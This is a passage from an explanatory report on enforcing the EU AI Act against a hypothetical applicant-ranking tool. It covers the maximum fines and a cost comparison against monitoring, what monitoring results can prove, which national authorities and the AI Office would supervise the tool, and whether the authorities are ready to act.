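The route also covers failure to correct a fault, through Article 16(j). It is less certain to cover a missed incident report, because Article 17(1)(i) requires only "procedures" for reporting. A provider that had good procedures but once ignored them might fall outside the list. It would still face a penalty, because member states must set penalties for every infringement of the Act, but the size would depend on national law. Employers that fail to suspend use can be fined under the list directly, because it includes Article 26.

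The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and mid-sized ones. Suppose the ranking tool's provider is a small company with a turnover of €10 million, which makes its maximum fine €300,000. If it needs 400 expert reviews a month at €10 each, the reviews cost €48,000 a year. On those figures alone, the provider would expect to save money by not monitoring if it put its yearly chance of the maximum fine below 16%.

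That calculation leaves out several factors that favour looking for faults. When an authority sets a fine, it must consider whether the company reported the infringement itself, how far it cooperated, what it did to reduce the harm and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that found the fault in June and fixed it within a week can expect to pay far less than one whose customers found it a year later. Planning to break down errors by age and then choosing not to would look intentional. Still, these factors reduce a fine only once someone has discovered the infringement, so inspections matter more than the maximum fine.

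### What good monitoring results are worth

If the tool had instead passed every monthly review, the provider could use those results to answer an authority, but they would not create a presumption of conformity. Under the Act, only compliance with harmonised standards or common specifications does that.

Monitoring results can still be persuasive evidence. If an authority reviewed 60 rankings and found six errors, the provider could reply that its experts had found only 192 errors in 4,800 rankings over the past year, a rate of 4%. A tool with that error rate would produce six or more errors in 60 rankings about 3% of the time, so the authority's result might be bad luck. It might also reflect a fault that began last week and doesn't show in a yearly average. The provider's record is a good reason for both sides to review a larger recent sample, though the record would carry more weight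 if the provider had not chosen the reviewers.

In other situations good results do not help:

- Under Article 82, an authority can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.
- Under Article 83, a missing declaration or registration is a breach however well the system performs.
- After a substantial modification, results from the old version cannot replace the new conformity assessment that Article 43(4) requires.

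### Who supervises the ranking tool

Each member state designates its own market surveillance authorities. Financial supervisors generally oversee AI systems that banks use in direct connection with financial services, and data protection authorities, or bodies with equivalent independence, oversee systems for policing, migration and justice. For recruitment, the choice is largely up to each country. The ranking tool's provider must report to the authorities in all three countries where the tool misranked people. These authorities can investigate jointly, with the AI Office coordinating.

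Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category has exceptions, including systems in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The ranking tool uses another company's model, so it stays with the national authorities. It would move to the AI Office if its provider built its own general-purpose model, or if the tool became part of a very large platform such as LinkedIn.

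Providers in these groups report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information on to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. This is an odd choice, because the harm may occur in another country. If a provider in Ireland had a tool that misranked applicants in Poland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but the provision does not mention the Polish one. The employers would usually remain under national supervision, because the AI Office's exclusive competence covers deployers only if they belong to the provider's group. The Polish authority might therefore first hear of the problem from an employer that had suspended the tool.

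A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. At 180 extra errors a month, a four-month wait could mean another 720 misranked applicants. The AI Office has stronger powers than many national authorities. It can accept binding commitments, impose daily penalties for defying its orders, and fine a breach of any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4). It can therefore punish a failure to monitor directly, as a breach of Article 72. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) indicates that the procedure is not yet settled.

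### Whether the authorities are ready

In June 2026, only nine member states had designated both kinds of authority, and it is unclear how many more have done so since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states shared their experiences of market surveillance on 18 November at a meeting of the AI Board, their coordinating body. This suggests that some authorities are at work, but they cannot have supervised high-risk systems yet because the requirements for those systems do not yet apply.

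The nearest precedent concerns general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the Commission's response to recent incidents at AI companies as the Act's first enforcement test. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) warns that future incidents may not be reportable under the Act, although one of these, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, was.

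The Commission has so far relied on asking the companies. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify AI companies' claims about themselves. National authorities will need the same capacity for high-risk systems, on a smaller scale. Checking the ranking tool would take 400 applications, 20 hours and a few people who know how to judge an applicant for a shop job. An authority that has to find those people after the report arrives will have trouble taking appropriate measures within seven days. The Commission must report on the authorities' money, technology and staff by 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for recruitment tools begin.
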